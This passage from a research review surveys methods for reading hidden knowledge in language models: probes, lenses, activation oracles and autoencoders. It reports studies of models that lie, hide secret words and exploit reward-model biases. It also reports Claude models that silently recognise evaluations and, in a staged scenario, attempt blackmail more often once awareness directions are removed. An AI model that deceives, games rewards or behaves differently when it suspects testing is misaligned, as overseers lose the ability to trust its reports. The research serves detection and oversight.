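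"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested six models on ten sets of questions. One model had trained on most of these sets. Across the other five, contrast-consistent search (CCS) was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers, corrected for bias towards one answer, were right 67.2% of the time, and logistic regression trained with labels was right 83.7% of the time.

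A more direct test of hidden content began the prompt with a series of wrongly answered questions, in the hope that the model would imitate them and answer wrongly too. This had little effect on most models, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on its activations rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The result suggests, but only weakly, that UnifiedQA still held right answers it had stopped giving, because a prefix with correct answers affected the models in much the same way. The prefix may have lowered accuracy only because it was unusual.

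Burns and colleagues also said that any truth probe can work only if the network is able to judge whether a text is true and actually does so while processing it. They didn't know when this happens.

### Alice's opinion

CCS rests on the idea that truth is one of very few features with this kind of consistency. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that it isn't. Take any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an odd number of letters, and let q be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Now consider a probe with p⁺ = q and p⁻ = 1 − q:

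consistency = [q − (1 − (1 − q))]² = 0

confidence = [the smaller of q and 1 − q]² = 0

A probe that counts letters therefore gets the same perfect loss as a probe that tracks the truth. The proof shows that such probes exist in theory, but not that a network's activations contain the property or that training would find it, so the researchers ran experiments.

In one experiment, researchers gave the 70-billion-weight model Chinchilla film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. CCS's accuracy at classifying the reviews fell to chance. In many of the runs, it separated the prompts perfectly by the added word instead.

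A more realistic version introduced a character called Alice, an expert whom everyone copies. After each review, the prompt gave her opinion, "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", again at random. CCS and the other label-free methods then predicted Alice's opinion, largely regardless of the review. This can happen because one version of the contrast pair ends with "I think it is positive" and the other with "I think it is negative", so exactly one of them matches Alice. A probe that detects the match is perfectly consistent and perfectly confident. As Farquhar and colleagues note, the probe may have detected only two matching words and nothing like a representation of Alice's beliefs, but the result would count against CCS either way.

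The effect had limits. For a model trained to follow instructions, the result was similarly clear only when the prompt repeated Alice's opinion several times. When the prompt only explained that Alice always gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism, almost half of the CCS runs reproduced her wrong answers, while the other label-free methods mostly stayed accurate.

In 2022, Burns suggested that a network would contain only a few truth-like features, so people could list them all and pick out the network's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues reply that a model trained on the internet benefits from representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people, so the list would be long. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) offers a way to remove the simpler distractions, which is to group the texts by whatever feature stands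 out and then subtract each group's own average. If the reviews that Alice likes and those she dislikes form separate groups, her opinion disappears just as "Yes" and "No" did. But this doesn't help distinguish what a network holds to be true from what it represents someone else as believing.

The objection applies much less to probes trained with labels. Farquhar and colleagues found that ordinary logistic regression worked well in all their experiments, because Alice's opinion was random and so didn't help predict the labels. They worry instead that labels record what people know, and that nobody has a settled procedure for finding out what the network knows.

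### Evidence that activations exceed outputs

A probe is most informative where experimenters know the output is wrong and can check whether the activations are right. Mei, Santana and Soto (2022) did this for both brains and networks in *Informative neural representations of unseen contents during higher-order processing in human brains*. People in a scanner saw pictures too briefly to tell what was in them (25 milliseconds, according to Freethink's *Neuroscience research triggers revision of a leading theory of consciousness*). A classifier could still tell from the scans whether the picture showed something animate or inanimate. It worked even when the researchers had trained it only on consciously seen pictures, so the brain must represent seen and unseen pictures partly in the same way.

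The researchers then simulated the effect with image-recognition networks. When the images were noisy enough, the networks failed to classify them, but a separate classifier could still recover the class from a hidden layer. That layer feeds the output directly, so the information was available to the network's last step, which did not extract it. Mei's thesis, *Assessing the representation of seen and unseen contents in human brains*, covers the same work. Mei and Soto (2025), in *Brain Representation in Conscious and Unconscious Vision*, later cautioned that decoding something from brain activity doesn't mean fully understanding how the brain represents it.

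In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) made models fail on purpose, rather than by accident as noise does. They further trained a separate copy of each of eight language models on each of 12 kinds of question, producing 96 altered models. Each learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a particular mistake when it contained "Bob". On addition problems, for example, a model given a "Bob" prompt learned to accept a sum only if its first digit was one too high.

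The researchers trained probes only on prompts with Alice and then applied them to prompts with Bob. A probe might have learned to predict the correct answer or merely what the model was about to output, since these are the same thing whenever Alice is answering. With Bob they come apart, and probes on the middle layers usually followed the correct answer. The best method was logistic regression on contrast pairs. To summarise its performance, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between untruthful and truthful behaviour it closed:

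share recovered = (probe's AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the score of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers, and the ceiling is the score of one trained on correct answers with Alice. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between them. In a harder test, the probe was trained on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. It scored 0.79, against a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, and so recovered about 75% of the gap.

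Bob's mistake in addition is defined in terms of the right answer, so the model may have to work out the true sum to get it wrong. That would explain why the model holds the sum, but not the results on other tasks. For example, Bob calls a review positive if it contains any word from a list of positive words, which doesn't require the model to understand the review. The best method still recovered 92% of the gap on that task in the harder test.

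The choice of layer matters a great deal, because in later layers some probes trained on Alice started to follow Bob's wrong answers. Mallen and colleagues therefore recommend using the earliest layer whose AUROC, measured above chance, reaches 95% of the best layer's. If the best layer scores 0.90, that is the first layer to reach 0.88. They also tried CCS. It rarely followed Bob, but it recovered only 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions, and 15% when trained as its inventors intended, on all the questions.

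These models hold correct answers partly because the researchers trained them to give those answers to Alice. Orgad and colleagues studied mistakes that models make without being trained to. They found that probes work best when they read the tokens of the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", rather than the end of the sentence. On Mistral-7b-instruct, a probe at that position detected wrong answers to trivia questions with an AUROC of 0.85, while the best score based on the model's output reached 0.75. On mathematics the figures were 0.92 and 0.71. The advantage was smaller for Llama 3 on the trivia questions, at 0.83 against 0.79.

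They also had the model answer each question 30 times and used the probe to choose among the answers. Accuracy changed little on questions the model usually got right, but sometimes rose by 30 to 40 percentage points on questions where it was mostly wrong or gave several different answers.

### Ranking the right answer first

Detecting mistakes is not quite the same as holding the right answer. A student may be well aware that an answer is a guess without having any idea what the correct one is, and a probe for errors might pick up something similar. Gekhman and colleagues designed the pairwise measure in *Inside-Out* with this in mind. For each question, it is:

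K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs of a right and a wrong answer)

One of their questions to Gemma 2 9B was which company produces the Volvo B58. It is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. The candidates scored as follows:

| Candidate | Correct | Output probability | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.080 |
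| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.465 |

Two right answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs. By output probability, "Volvo" ranks above three wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" above none, so K is 3/8. The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly, so K is 1. But it gives no candidate a probability as high as 0.5, so it would have rejected them all if used as a simple true-or-false test, and it ranks "Volvo" only narrowly above "BMW Group". The evidence therefore comes from comparing candidates, and researchers can learn little from a single one.

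Gekhman and colleagues also partly address the worry about labels. They trained the probe mostly on questions the model had answered correctly, so the labels came from facts it very likely held.

The size of the gap depends on what counts as output. The researchers also showed each model a candidate answer, asked whether it was correct, and measured the probability of "True". This ranked answers better than the probability of producing them, and it is the main reason Llama's gap was so small. When asked, Llama will apparently confirm much of the information that it doesn't produce on its own.

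In practice the gains were modest. When the probe picked the best of 1,000 sampled answers, average accuracy rose from 21.2% to 23.7%. It reached 32.0% when the researchers added the correct answer to any set of candidates that lacked it. They tested only models with 7 to 9 billion weights, and their results don't show whether the gap shrinks as models grow.

### Transfer to new topics and newer models

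If networks have a general representation of truth, a probe trained on one topic should work on others. Burns and colleagues reported that CCS transferred well between very different tasks. Orgad and colleagues tested how much of such transfer required access to activations. Their probes scored above chance on most unfamiliar tasks, but a score calculated from the output probabilities alone usually did about as well. The probes had a clear advantage only when the training and test tasks called for similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. They concluded that models have several notions of truth rather than one.

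These results date from 2022 and 2024 and came from small or old models. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes on simple examples of honesty and dishonesty, then tested them on Llama-3.3-70B in more realistic scenarios, such as one where the model conceals insider trading. The AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999, but the researchers still considered the probes too weak to be a robust defence.

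*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that, in the same model, probes trained on any one of five types of truth worked well on the other four. They failed on sycophantic lying, in which the model tells users what they want to hear, and on lying in settings that invert the expected answer. But a probe trained on all of these domains together did well on all of them.

The example with two activations shows how both results can hold. Suppose that being true shifts the activations by (2, −1) for statements about rivers and by (−1, 3) for replies to a flattered user. The probe trained on rivers has the weights (2, −1). On the replies, truth changes its score by 2 × (−1) − 1 × 3 = −5, so it ranks true replies below false ones. But truth raises the score of a probe with the weights (1, 1) by 1 for rivers and by 2 for the replies, so that probe works for both. When a probe fails to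 transfer, then, there may still be a general direction that its training examples did not single out.

Part of the problem seems to come from the further training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reports that probes transfer much better to sycophancy in models that have not had this training.

A probe can even score far below chance without any loss of information. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) analyses probes trained only on situations in which the model has to answer truthfully. The true answer and the prescribed answer are always the same in those situations, so the probe may learn either. In a yes-or-no game where the model has to deceive, they are always opposite. A probe that learned the prescribed answer might then have an AUROC of 0.1 for truth, and reversing its scores would raise that to 0.9. As in Mallen and colleagues'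 experiments, the probes tracked the truth in the middle layers and reversed only in later ones. If labelled examples of deception exist, the remedy is to train on both kinds of situation.

Other tests suggest that what a probe detects depends a good deal on its training examples. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tried eight earlier probes on models playing characters who assert falsehoods, and found that a probe trained on bare factual statements can perform poorly on text in chat format. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) trained separate probes for 16 types of deception, mainly on the small model Gemma 2 9B. Only 8 of the 16 probes were among the three best at detecting the type they were trained on. Many of the probes easily detected some types, such as hoaxes and forgeries, so the probes may partly share a general signal of intent to deceive.

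Results on newer models are mostly encouraging. *Did you lie?* (2026) examines models including DeepSeek-V3.2 and several from the Qwen 3.5 and 3.6 families. After the model replies, the researchers ask "Did you lie in the last message?" and probe the activations at its yes-or-no answer. The median balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies cleared, was 0.82. For example, a probe that caught 65% of lies and cleared 99% of honest replies would score 0.82. Asking instead whether the model had been honest, or whether its answer was truthful, gave 0.79. Because this method reads activations that exist only after the extra question, it can't show that the network represented its reply as a lie before being asked.

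*Telling FIBS* (2026) covers nine models, including Kimi K3 and a Qwen model with 397 billion weights. In one test, the researchers elicited a model's belief and then pressured it to answer differently. The probe had to detect whether the answer under pressure matched the belief, without access to the model's written reasoning. Another test used political questions on which models developed in China often repeat the Chinese government's position. In a comparison of probe designs, a set of linear probes reached an AUROC of 0.89, and a more elaborate design, EFC, reached 0.98.

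These figures are impressive for large, recent models, but they support a narrower claim than that probes can detect hidden knowledge in general. The researchers could check the probe against the model's belief only because another question had already elicited that belief. A probe for falsehood also detects only that an answer is false. This reveals the truth for a yes-or-no question, but for a question like which company produces the Volvo B58, any other manufacturer could still be the right answer. The more elaborate probe scored better, but its complexity makes it harder to argue that it was too simple to compute the answer itself.

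## The case for translating activations into words

A probe detects only the property it was trained to detect. A probe for lies, for example, won't reveal that a model has inferred the user's nationality. Defenders of verbalizers see this as the main weakness of probes, since the most important hidden content may be something nobody thought to look for. A verbalizer describes activations in ordinary language, so it isn't limited to properties chosen in advance and can reveal things its user didn't expect.

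Early versions of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian, Arabic or another language to a message written entirely in English. To find out why, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used a verbalizer to describe the model's activations. In a conversation that ended in Russian, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began. The user's mention of vodka didn't seem to be the cause, because the references to Russian started before that word and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. The researchers began to suspect that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer left in its original language, and they later found such examples. They find it hard to imagine what question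 they could have asked with a more targeted tool to learn the same thing.

Tools for translating activations into words differ in how much of their output comes from the tool rather than the activations. The simplest are fixed calculations that return a list of words. The most elaborate are language models that generate whole paragraphs, which can include invented details.

### Reading a middle layer as if it were the last

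The logit lens needs no training at all. It takes the output matrix, the weights that normally turn the final residual stream into token scores, and applies it to the residual stream at a middle layer. Leaving out a rescaling step:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W h)

Here h is the residual stream at the chosen layer and W is the output matrix. The result is what the model would output if the remaining layers added nothing. Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so a middle layer may already use much the same format as the last one.

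In a toy network with two activations and two words, the first activation is the score for "Texas" and the second is the score for "Austin". Partway through the layers, on the prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the residual stream is (3, 1), and the logit lens gives "Texas" a probability of 88%. The later layers add (−3, 4), so the final vector is (0, 5) and the model outputs "Austin".

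The logit lens goes wrong when a layer stores the same information in a different arrangement. If an earlier layer keeps its two activations in the opposite order, Texas appears there as (1, 3) and the lens returns "Austin". Anthropic's Jacobian lens, introduced in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, corrects for this. It works in three steps:

1. Calculate how much each number in the final vector would change if one number in the middle vector changed very slightly. Do this for the final vectors at the same position and at all later ones. The table of these rates of change is called a Jacobian.
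2. Average the tables over many positions in a thousand texts. This gives one matrix, J, for each layer.
3. Multiply the middle vector by J before applying the output matrix.

Jacobian lens(h) = softmax(W J h)

In the example, J would put the two activations back in order, turning (1, 3) into (3, 1), and the lens would return "Texas".

The averaging matters because a pattern's effect depends on the text. In the Dallas prompt, strengthening the pattern for Texas makes "Austin" more likely, so a Jacobian from that prompt alone might translate the pattern as "Austin". Averaged across a thousand unrelated texts, the pattern's main effect should be to make "Texas" more likely, immediately or later in the text. The lens therefore identifies concepts that the model could put into words, whether or not it ever does. An older variant, the tuned lens, trains its matrix to predict the model's output.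 The researchers found that it tends to show the final answer instead of the intermediate steps.

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main model studied, the first third of the layers gave mostly meaningless words and the last few gave the next token. The layers in between often gave words that appeared in neither the prompt nor the reply.

### Swapping one concept for another

A plausible list of words could still have nothing to do with how the model reaches its answer. The researchers therefore tested whether changing the concept changes the answer. The lens assigns every token a direction in each layer. To exchange two concepts, they measured how much of the residual stream lay along each direction and swapped the amounts:

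h′ = h + (b − a) v₁ + (a − b) v₂

Here v₁ and v₂ are the two directions, and a and b are their strengths in h. If "spider" has a strength of 5 and "ant" has 0, the swap gives "spider" 0 and "ant" 5, and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged.

The model completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8", and the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changes the answer to "6". Across 50 such prompts, each with one unspoken step, the swap made the new answer the most likely one in 70% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

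The direction for "spider" might contain a little of "8", in which case the swap would have changed the answer directly. To check this, the researchers also swapped the answers. Swapping the unspoken concept took effect about 17 percent earlier in the stack of layers than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model uses the concept before it computes the answer.

They also built a separate representation of each unspoken concept by averaging activations, much as in a difference-of-means probe, and split it into a combination of up to 25 lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only 10–15% of the variation in the representation, but swapping it changed the answer on 61% of 90 prompts, compared with 28% for swapping the remainder. When they held the lens part fixed while swapping the remainder, only 6% of answers changed. Simple probes use whatever separates the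 classes, so they could easily rely on the remainder, which makes up most of the representation but has little effect on the answer.

The same swap can also change the answers to different questions, though less reliably. Replacing "France" with "China" made the model give China's capital, language or continent, depending on the question. In 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 swaps succeeded, and 101 succeeded when the researchers doubled the strength of the swaps. Most failures involved concepts that the lens had detected only weakly, and swaps of number words succeeded least often.

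### Silent arithmetic while copying

The model can also hold a concept that has nothing to do with the text it is writing. The researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while working out 3² − 2 in its head. When they applied the Jacobian lens in the middle of "crookedly", the top words in earlier layers were "arithmetic" and "math", followed in later layers by "nine" and then "seven". In the final layers, the top word was "edly", the next piece of "crookedly". The model wrote only the copied sentence.

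The target content almost never appeared unless the model was told to think about something else. With that instruction, it appeared on a substantial share of trials, and more often in larger models. When the model was told to think about citrus fruits instead, "orange" appeared, but this is weaker evidence of deliberate control because merely mentioning a concept could make it appear almost as strongly. The arithmetic is more convincing because the prompt contained neither "nine" nor "seven".

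The lens only shows that the result was present while the model copied the sentence. A different test provides causal evidence that such steps affect the calculation. Given "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Opus 4.5 answers 49, and the lens shows 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers. When the researchers replaced activations at different depths, the depths that affected the calculation matched those the lens had indicated.

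The model also uses a lot of information that it doesn't hold in this form. The researchers gave it a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French". The model then answered "French" when asked for the language, and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

In another test, the model correctly continued a text with lines of a fixed width, although the lens showed no numbers. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared in the lens and the model answered "46". Swapping the forties for the sixties changed this answer to "65" but did not affect where the model broke its lines. The model may therefore hold and use information that the lens does not show.

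The lens is also limited to concepts that correspond to a single token, and the combinations of directions it finds never explained more than 10% of the variation in the activations. Nearly all the results come from Anthropic's closed models, although Hugging Face's *J-Space* sets out to reproduce a small example on an open one.

### Training a model to answer questions about activations

A list of words can be hard to interpret. "Fake" might mean that the model has classified an email as fake, or that it is planning to write a fake one. A language model that reads activations could explain which meaning applies.

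In 2024, Pan and colleagues proposed LatentQA, a way to train one model to describe another's activations in words. They give a model an instruction, such as to act like a pirate, and record its activations during the conversation that follows. They insert those activations into a second model, the verbalizer, and ask it a question about the first model's behaviour. Another model that can see the original instruction supplies the correct answer, and the verbalizer trains on many such examples.

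Anthropic extended this into Activation Oracles. An oracle usually starts as a copy of the model it will read. Its prompt contains placeholder tokens followed by a question in plain English, and the software adds one activation vector to the oracle's residual stream at each placeholder. Researchers train it to answer questions about instructions, to answer yes-or-no questions such as whether a text is positive, and to predict the words just before or after the point where the activation came from. The prediction task needs no human labels, so researchers can collect as many examples as they like.

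The designers tested their oracles on four tasks, three of which used the models that Cywiński and colleagues had trained to keep secrets. One of these models gave clues to a secret word but never said it. The designers took its activations at the token that marks the start of the assistant's turn and asked an oracle, "What is the secret word?" The oracles matched or beat the best earlier method on three of the four tasks. On the fourth, ordinary prompting could get the model to reveal its secret.

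Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, repeated the secret-word test with an open model, Qwen3-8B, and five words: leaf, moon, wave, flag and book. For models trained only to give clues without saying the word, an ordinary oracle identified the exact word 94% of the time, averaged over five kinds of prompt, including some where the reply contained little or no clue. It was harder to recover the word from models that were also trained to refuse.

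### Descriptions that must be good enough to rebuild the activation

An oracle still depends on someone asking the right question, and a question can mislead it much as "Was he wearing a kilt?" can mislead a witness. Natural Language Autoencoders, the tools that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used on the Russian replies, do without questions. They consist of two models trained together. The verbalizer turns an activation into a description, and the reconstructor tries to turn the description back into the activation. Training reduces the average squared distance between the original and the reconstruction:

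loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖², where z is a description that the verbalizer wrote for h

Here h is the activation and R(z) is the reconstruction. Progress is measured by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − loss / (loss from always guessing the average activation)

If always guessing the average gives a loss of 0.5 and the reconstructions give 0.15, the fraction is 0.7.

Both models start as copies of the model whose activations are being translated. They are first trained on summaries, written by Claude Opus 4.5, of what a language model might be attending to in a text. This brings the fraction to between 0.3 and 0.4. In the main stage, the verbalizer writes descriptions and gets a higher reward the closer the reconstruction is to the original activation, while the reconstructor learns from the same examples. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing from changing too much. The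 finished systems reach 0.6 to 0.8.

The objective does not require a description to be true, or even readable. The two models could have developed a private code that carried the information in the choice or order of words. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the text.

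### Signs that a model suspects a test

Developers test how a model behaves in staged situations, such as one where it could blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. The results are less informative if the model recognises the test, which it may do without saying so. In one such scenario, Claude Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail anyone and never mentioned a test in its written reasoning. But the descriptions of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

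Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs of test awareness in 16 evaluations of Opus 4.6, seven of its alignment with human intentions and nine of its capabilities. They took 50 random tokens from each transcript's replies and had the verbalizer describe the activation at each. Another model judged whether each description showed awareness of a test, and a transcript counted as aware if at least one did. This judge agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions. The researchers also checked whether Opus 4.6 had written that it suspected a test.

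More than 5% of transcripts showed signs of awareness of being tested in 10 of the 16 evaluations. In seven of those 10, the model never mentioned a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports such signs in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive actions while coding and 26% of those from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified.

Counting a transcript on the strength of one description in 50 makes false alarms a serious worry. If each description had a 0.5% chance of being wrongly flagged, and the errors were independent, the share of transcripts flagged by mistake would be:

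1 − 0.995⁵⁰ ≈ 22%

But the same procedure flagged less than 1% of ordinary conversations with Claude that users had agreed to let Anthropic train on. It also flagged two of 50 transcripts of Anthropic staff using the model for coding, and both were about designing evaluations. So false alarms must be rare, at least in ordinary use.

This comparison between tests and real use was the first of three checks. In the second, the researchers used steering, which means adding a vector to a network's activations to see what changes. They made the vector by taking the activations for a prompt saying that the model was being tested and subtracting those for a matched prompt that didn't. They then added or subtracted this vector while the model worked. In all six evaluations, adding it raised the measured awareness and subtracting it lowered it. In the third check, the researchers rewrote the prompts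 of 11 evaluations to look more realistic. They turned a chemistry exam question, for example, into a message from someone who had just run the experiment. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same in all 11, though several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

None of these checks fully rules out that the verbalizer recognised the tests by itself. Tests and real conversations contain different text, and so do the original and rewritten prompts, so a verbalizer that recovered enough of the text to spot an exam question could have produced both results. Steering is a better check because the prompts stay the same. But the researchers added the vector at every layer, including the one the verbalizer reads, so measured awareness may have risen partly because the verbalizer detected the added vector. The drop after subtraction is more informative, since it suggests that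 the activations already contained something that subtraction removed.

The measure also misses awareness that the model states outright. In the blackmail evaluation, the model's writing mentioned suspecting a test more often than the descriptions did, and the descriptions missed this suspicion even at tokens right next to such a remark. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that their percentages are useful only for comparing conditions. A figure of 26% doesn't mean that the model was 26% sure, or that it recognised exactly 26% of the problems as tests.

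The Jacobian lens provides separate, direct evidence that unstated suspicion can affect behaviour, though in Sonnet 4.5 rather than Opus 4.6. When Sonnet 4.5 read the blackmail scenario, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything. After researchers removed the directions for these and related words, such as "simulation" and "benchmark", the share of runs in which the model wrote that it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%. Blackmail attempts rose from 0 of 180 runs to 13 of 180. The model still refused on ethical grounds in most runs, so suspicion was only part of the reason for its good behaviour.

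### Whether a description adds anything to the input text

A verbalizer may add information that the activations never contained. In *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue that this alone may explain many early successes. They define privileged information as information that is available only by inspecting the model's internal state.

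They began with six sets of factual questions that earlier researchers had used to evaluate verbalizers, on subjects such as currencies and athletes' sports. For Llama 3.1, a verbalizer trained with LatentQA answered 64% correctly from the activations. The same model also scored 64% when given only the input text and the question. For Ministral, accuracy was 68% from the text and 61% from the activations. These questions therefore can't show that a verbalizer reveals anything about the target model's own processing.

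Next, they trained a model to reconstruct the input text from activations and had another model answer the questions from the reconstruction. This method matched the verbalizer's accuracy on most of the question sets, so verbalizers could work by recovering the text.

Their last experiment used facts that only the target model had learned. They trained it on biographies of invented people, with details such as country of origin and favourite food. When these facts fitted the stereotypes associated with the names, the LatentQA verbalizer gave the right country 72% of the time, probably guessing many of them from the name. When the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, accuracy fell to near zero in most categories. When both the names and the facts were made up, it was zero in every category. In an extended version, a simple probe recovered about 25% of the made-up facts from the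 target's activations, compared with 10% by chance, so the activations did contain some of the information. The verbalizer still scored zero, even though the researchers had trained it on the same kind of biographies.

Li and colleagues' results show the need for two controls. The first is a reader that gets the text but not the activations. Any advantage the verbalizer has over that reader must come from the activations. The second is a test for information that is in neither the text nor the verbalizer's weights. The secret-word experiments come close to this. The oracle trains on the original model, before the secret exists, so its weights can't encode which word a particular model is hiding. Clues in the model's reply could still give the word away, so Bersia and Gaintseva included prompts that produced uninformative replies, and recovery remained strong for the models trained only to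 give clues.

These successes don't necessarily conflict with the failure on invented biographies. The oracle already has the concept "moon" and only needs to detect that the concept is unusually active. To report that a made-up person likes a made-up food, it would have to express something it has never encountered. Verbalizers may be able to read new combinations of familiar concepts but not new facts, though nobody seems to have tested this directly.

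Natural Language Autoencoders did well in a test that lacks the second control. An AI auditor had to find out why a specially trained version of Claude Haiku 3.5 behaved oddly, for instance by putting chocolate in every recipe. The model had learned from invented documents that the system that scores answers during training has certain biases, and it had learned to exploit them. Even without access to the training data, the auditor found this motive 12–15% of the time with an autoencoder, compared with less than 3% without one. But the verbalizer had started as a copy of the odd model, so its own weights contained traces of the invented documents. This doesn't matter to an auditor who only wants the answer, but it makes it harder to tell whether the description came from the activation or from the verbalizer.

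The Jacobian lens is less open to this criticism because it is a fixed calculation with no general knowledge. Its matrix reflects how the model processes text on average, but it can't supply a fact such as a country's currency. The concept swaps also show that the target model itself uses what the lens finds.

### Oracles that stop seeing one concept

It would be natural to expect an oracle to get better at reading a model if it trains on that model's activations. Bersia and Gaintseva found the opposite. They trained some oracles on activations from the secret-keeping models, using the usual questions, and then asked each oracle for the secret word of a model that hid either the same word or a different one:

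| Source of the oracle's training activations | Exact word named | Word or close associate named |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, with no secret | 94% | 99% |
| Model hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| Model hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

These figures are for the models trained only to give clues. For those that also refused, all the oracles did worse and the differences were smaller.

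An oracle trained on the "leaf" model was bad at finding "leaf" in particular. On models that hid both "leaf" and "moon", it gave a low probability to "leaf" and a much higher one to "moon", and the oracle trained on "moon" did the reverse. Each oracle probably learned to ignore its word's pattern because the pattern was present throughout training but never helped to answer a question.

The information did reach the oracle, since a probe on the oracle's activations could still identify the word far more often than chance. Undoing the oracle's training in its middle layers, especially layers 18 to 23, restored some of its ability to name the word. The experiment covers only one small model and five words, so the effect may not generalize. But it gives researchers a reason to use an oracle trained on the original model, to compare it with other oracles, and to plant a known concept to see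 whether the oracle reports it. An oracle's negative answer is weak evidence until the oracle has passed a test like that, and even then it may have other blind spots.

### Fluent descriptions that are false

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that autoencoder descriptions often made false claims about the input, and that these didn't become rarer with training. One description of the activations for a couplet about a carrot included the supposed quotation "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", which appeared nowhere in the text.

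The researchers looked for ways to tell true claims from false ones, using texts where they could check the answer. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than specific ones. For example, a description might correctly identify the topic as Korean history but name a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. True claims were also more likely to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. On average, deleting a true claim worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this is weak evidence about any single claim.

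Oracles also give fabricated answers. The same researchers found that rewording a question could raise or lower an oracle's score by about ten percentage points, and that a false answer can be harder to recognise because it fits the question. They consider a description that mentions Russian unprompted better evidence than a "yes" to "Is the user Russian?"

All these checks use claims about the input text, which anyone can verify by reading it. Reading the text can't verify a claim that the model expects a reward or is planning a rhyme, so the researchers tested such claims by editing the description and watching what the model did. One test used the couplet about the carrot that Lindsey and colleagues had used earlier, which Opus 4.6 also completes with "rabbit". The description at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "habit" to "house",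 ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to the model's activations. About half of the time, the next line ended in "mouse" or "house". This shows that the activation affects the rhyme, but adding a vector for "mouse" might make the word more likely anywhere.

A second edit avoided that problem. The user asked for a random odd number, while the instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the descriptions of its activations did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered the model with the difference between the two versions. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than when steered with a random vector. The edit itself didn't call for an odd number, so its effect suggests that the description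 had captured what the model represented about the reward. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through the public version of the model.

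## The case for giving the network a second cue

Probes and verbalizers can only find information that is present in the activations they read, and a network may not activate a piece of information until it needs it. Cywiński and colleagues observed this in the models they had trained to keep secrets. Such a model can refuse to reveal its secret without retrieving it, so the activations during the refusal often contain no trace of the secret.

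Defenders of the second cue argue that researchers should then give the network something related to the unreported content and measure its response. The response may appear in what the model writes or in its activations, much as the fingers of a burglar who stole a teapot may sweat when he hears the word "teapot". The cue must not reveal the content unless it comes with equally plausible decoys.

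### Recognising an answer among decoys

*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapts the Concealed Information Test to language models. Its method, the Probe of Internal Recognition (PIR), gives a model a multiple-choice question and checks its activations for signs that it recognises one option as correct, whatever it then answers. The paper is a single-author preprint from September 2026.

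The method has four steps:

1. Collect questions that the model answers correctly when nothing gives it a reason to hide the answer.
2. Run each question with its options through the model, and copy the residual stream at the last token of each option, in one layer. This gives one vector x per option.
3. For each question, subtract the average vector of the wrong options from the vector of the right one. The average of these differences is called the item-contrast direction, w.
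4. For a new question, score each option by its match with w. The option with the highest score counts as the one the model recognises.

In symbols:

w = average over known questions of (x of the right option − average x of the wrong options)

score of an option = w · x

This closely resembles a difference-of-means probe. The main change is that PIR compares options within the same question, which cancels out anything all the options share, such as the topic.

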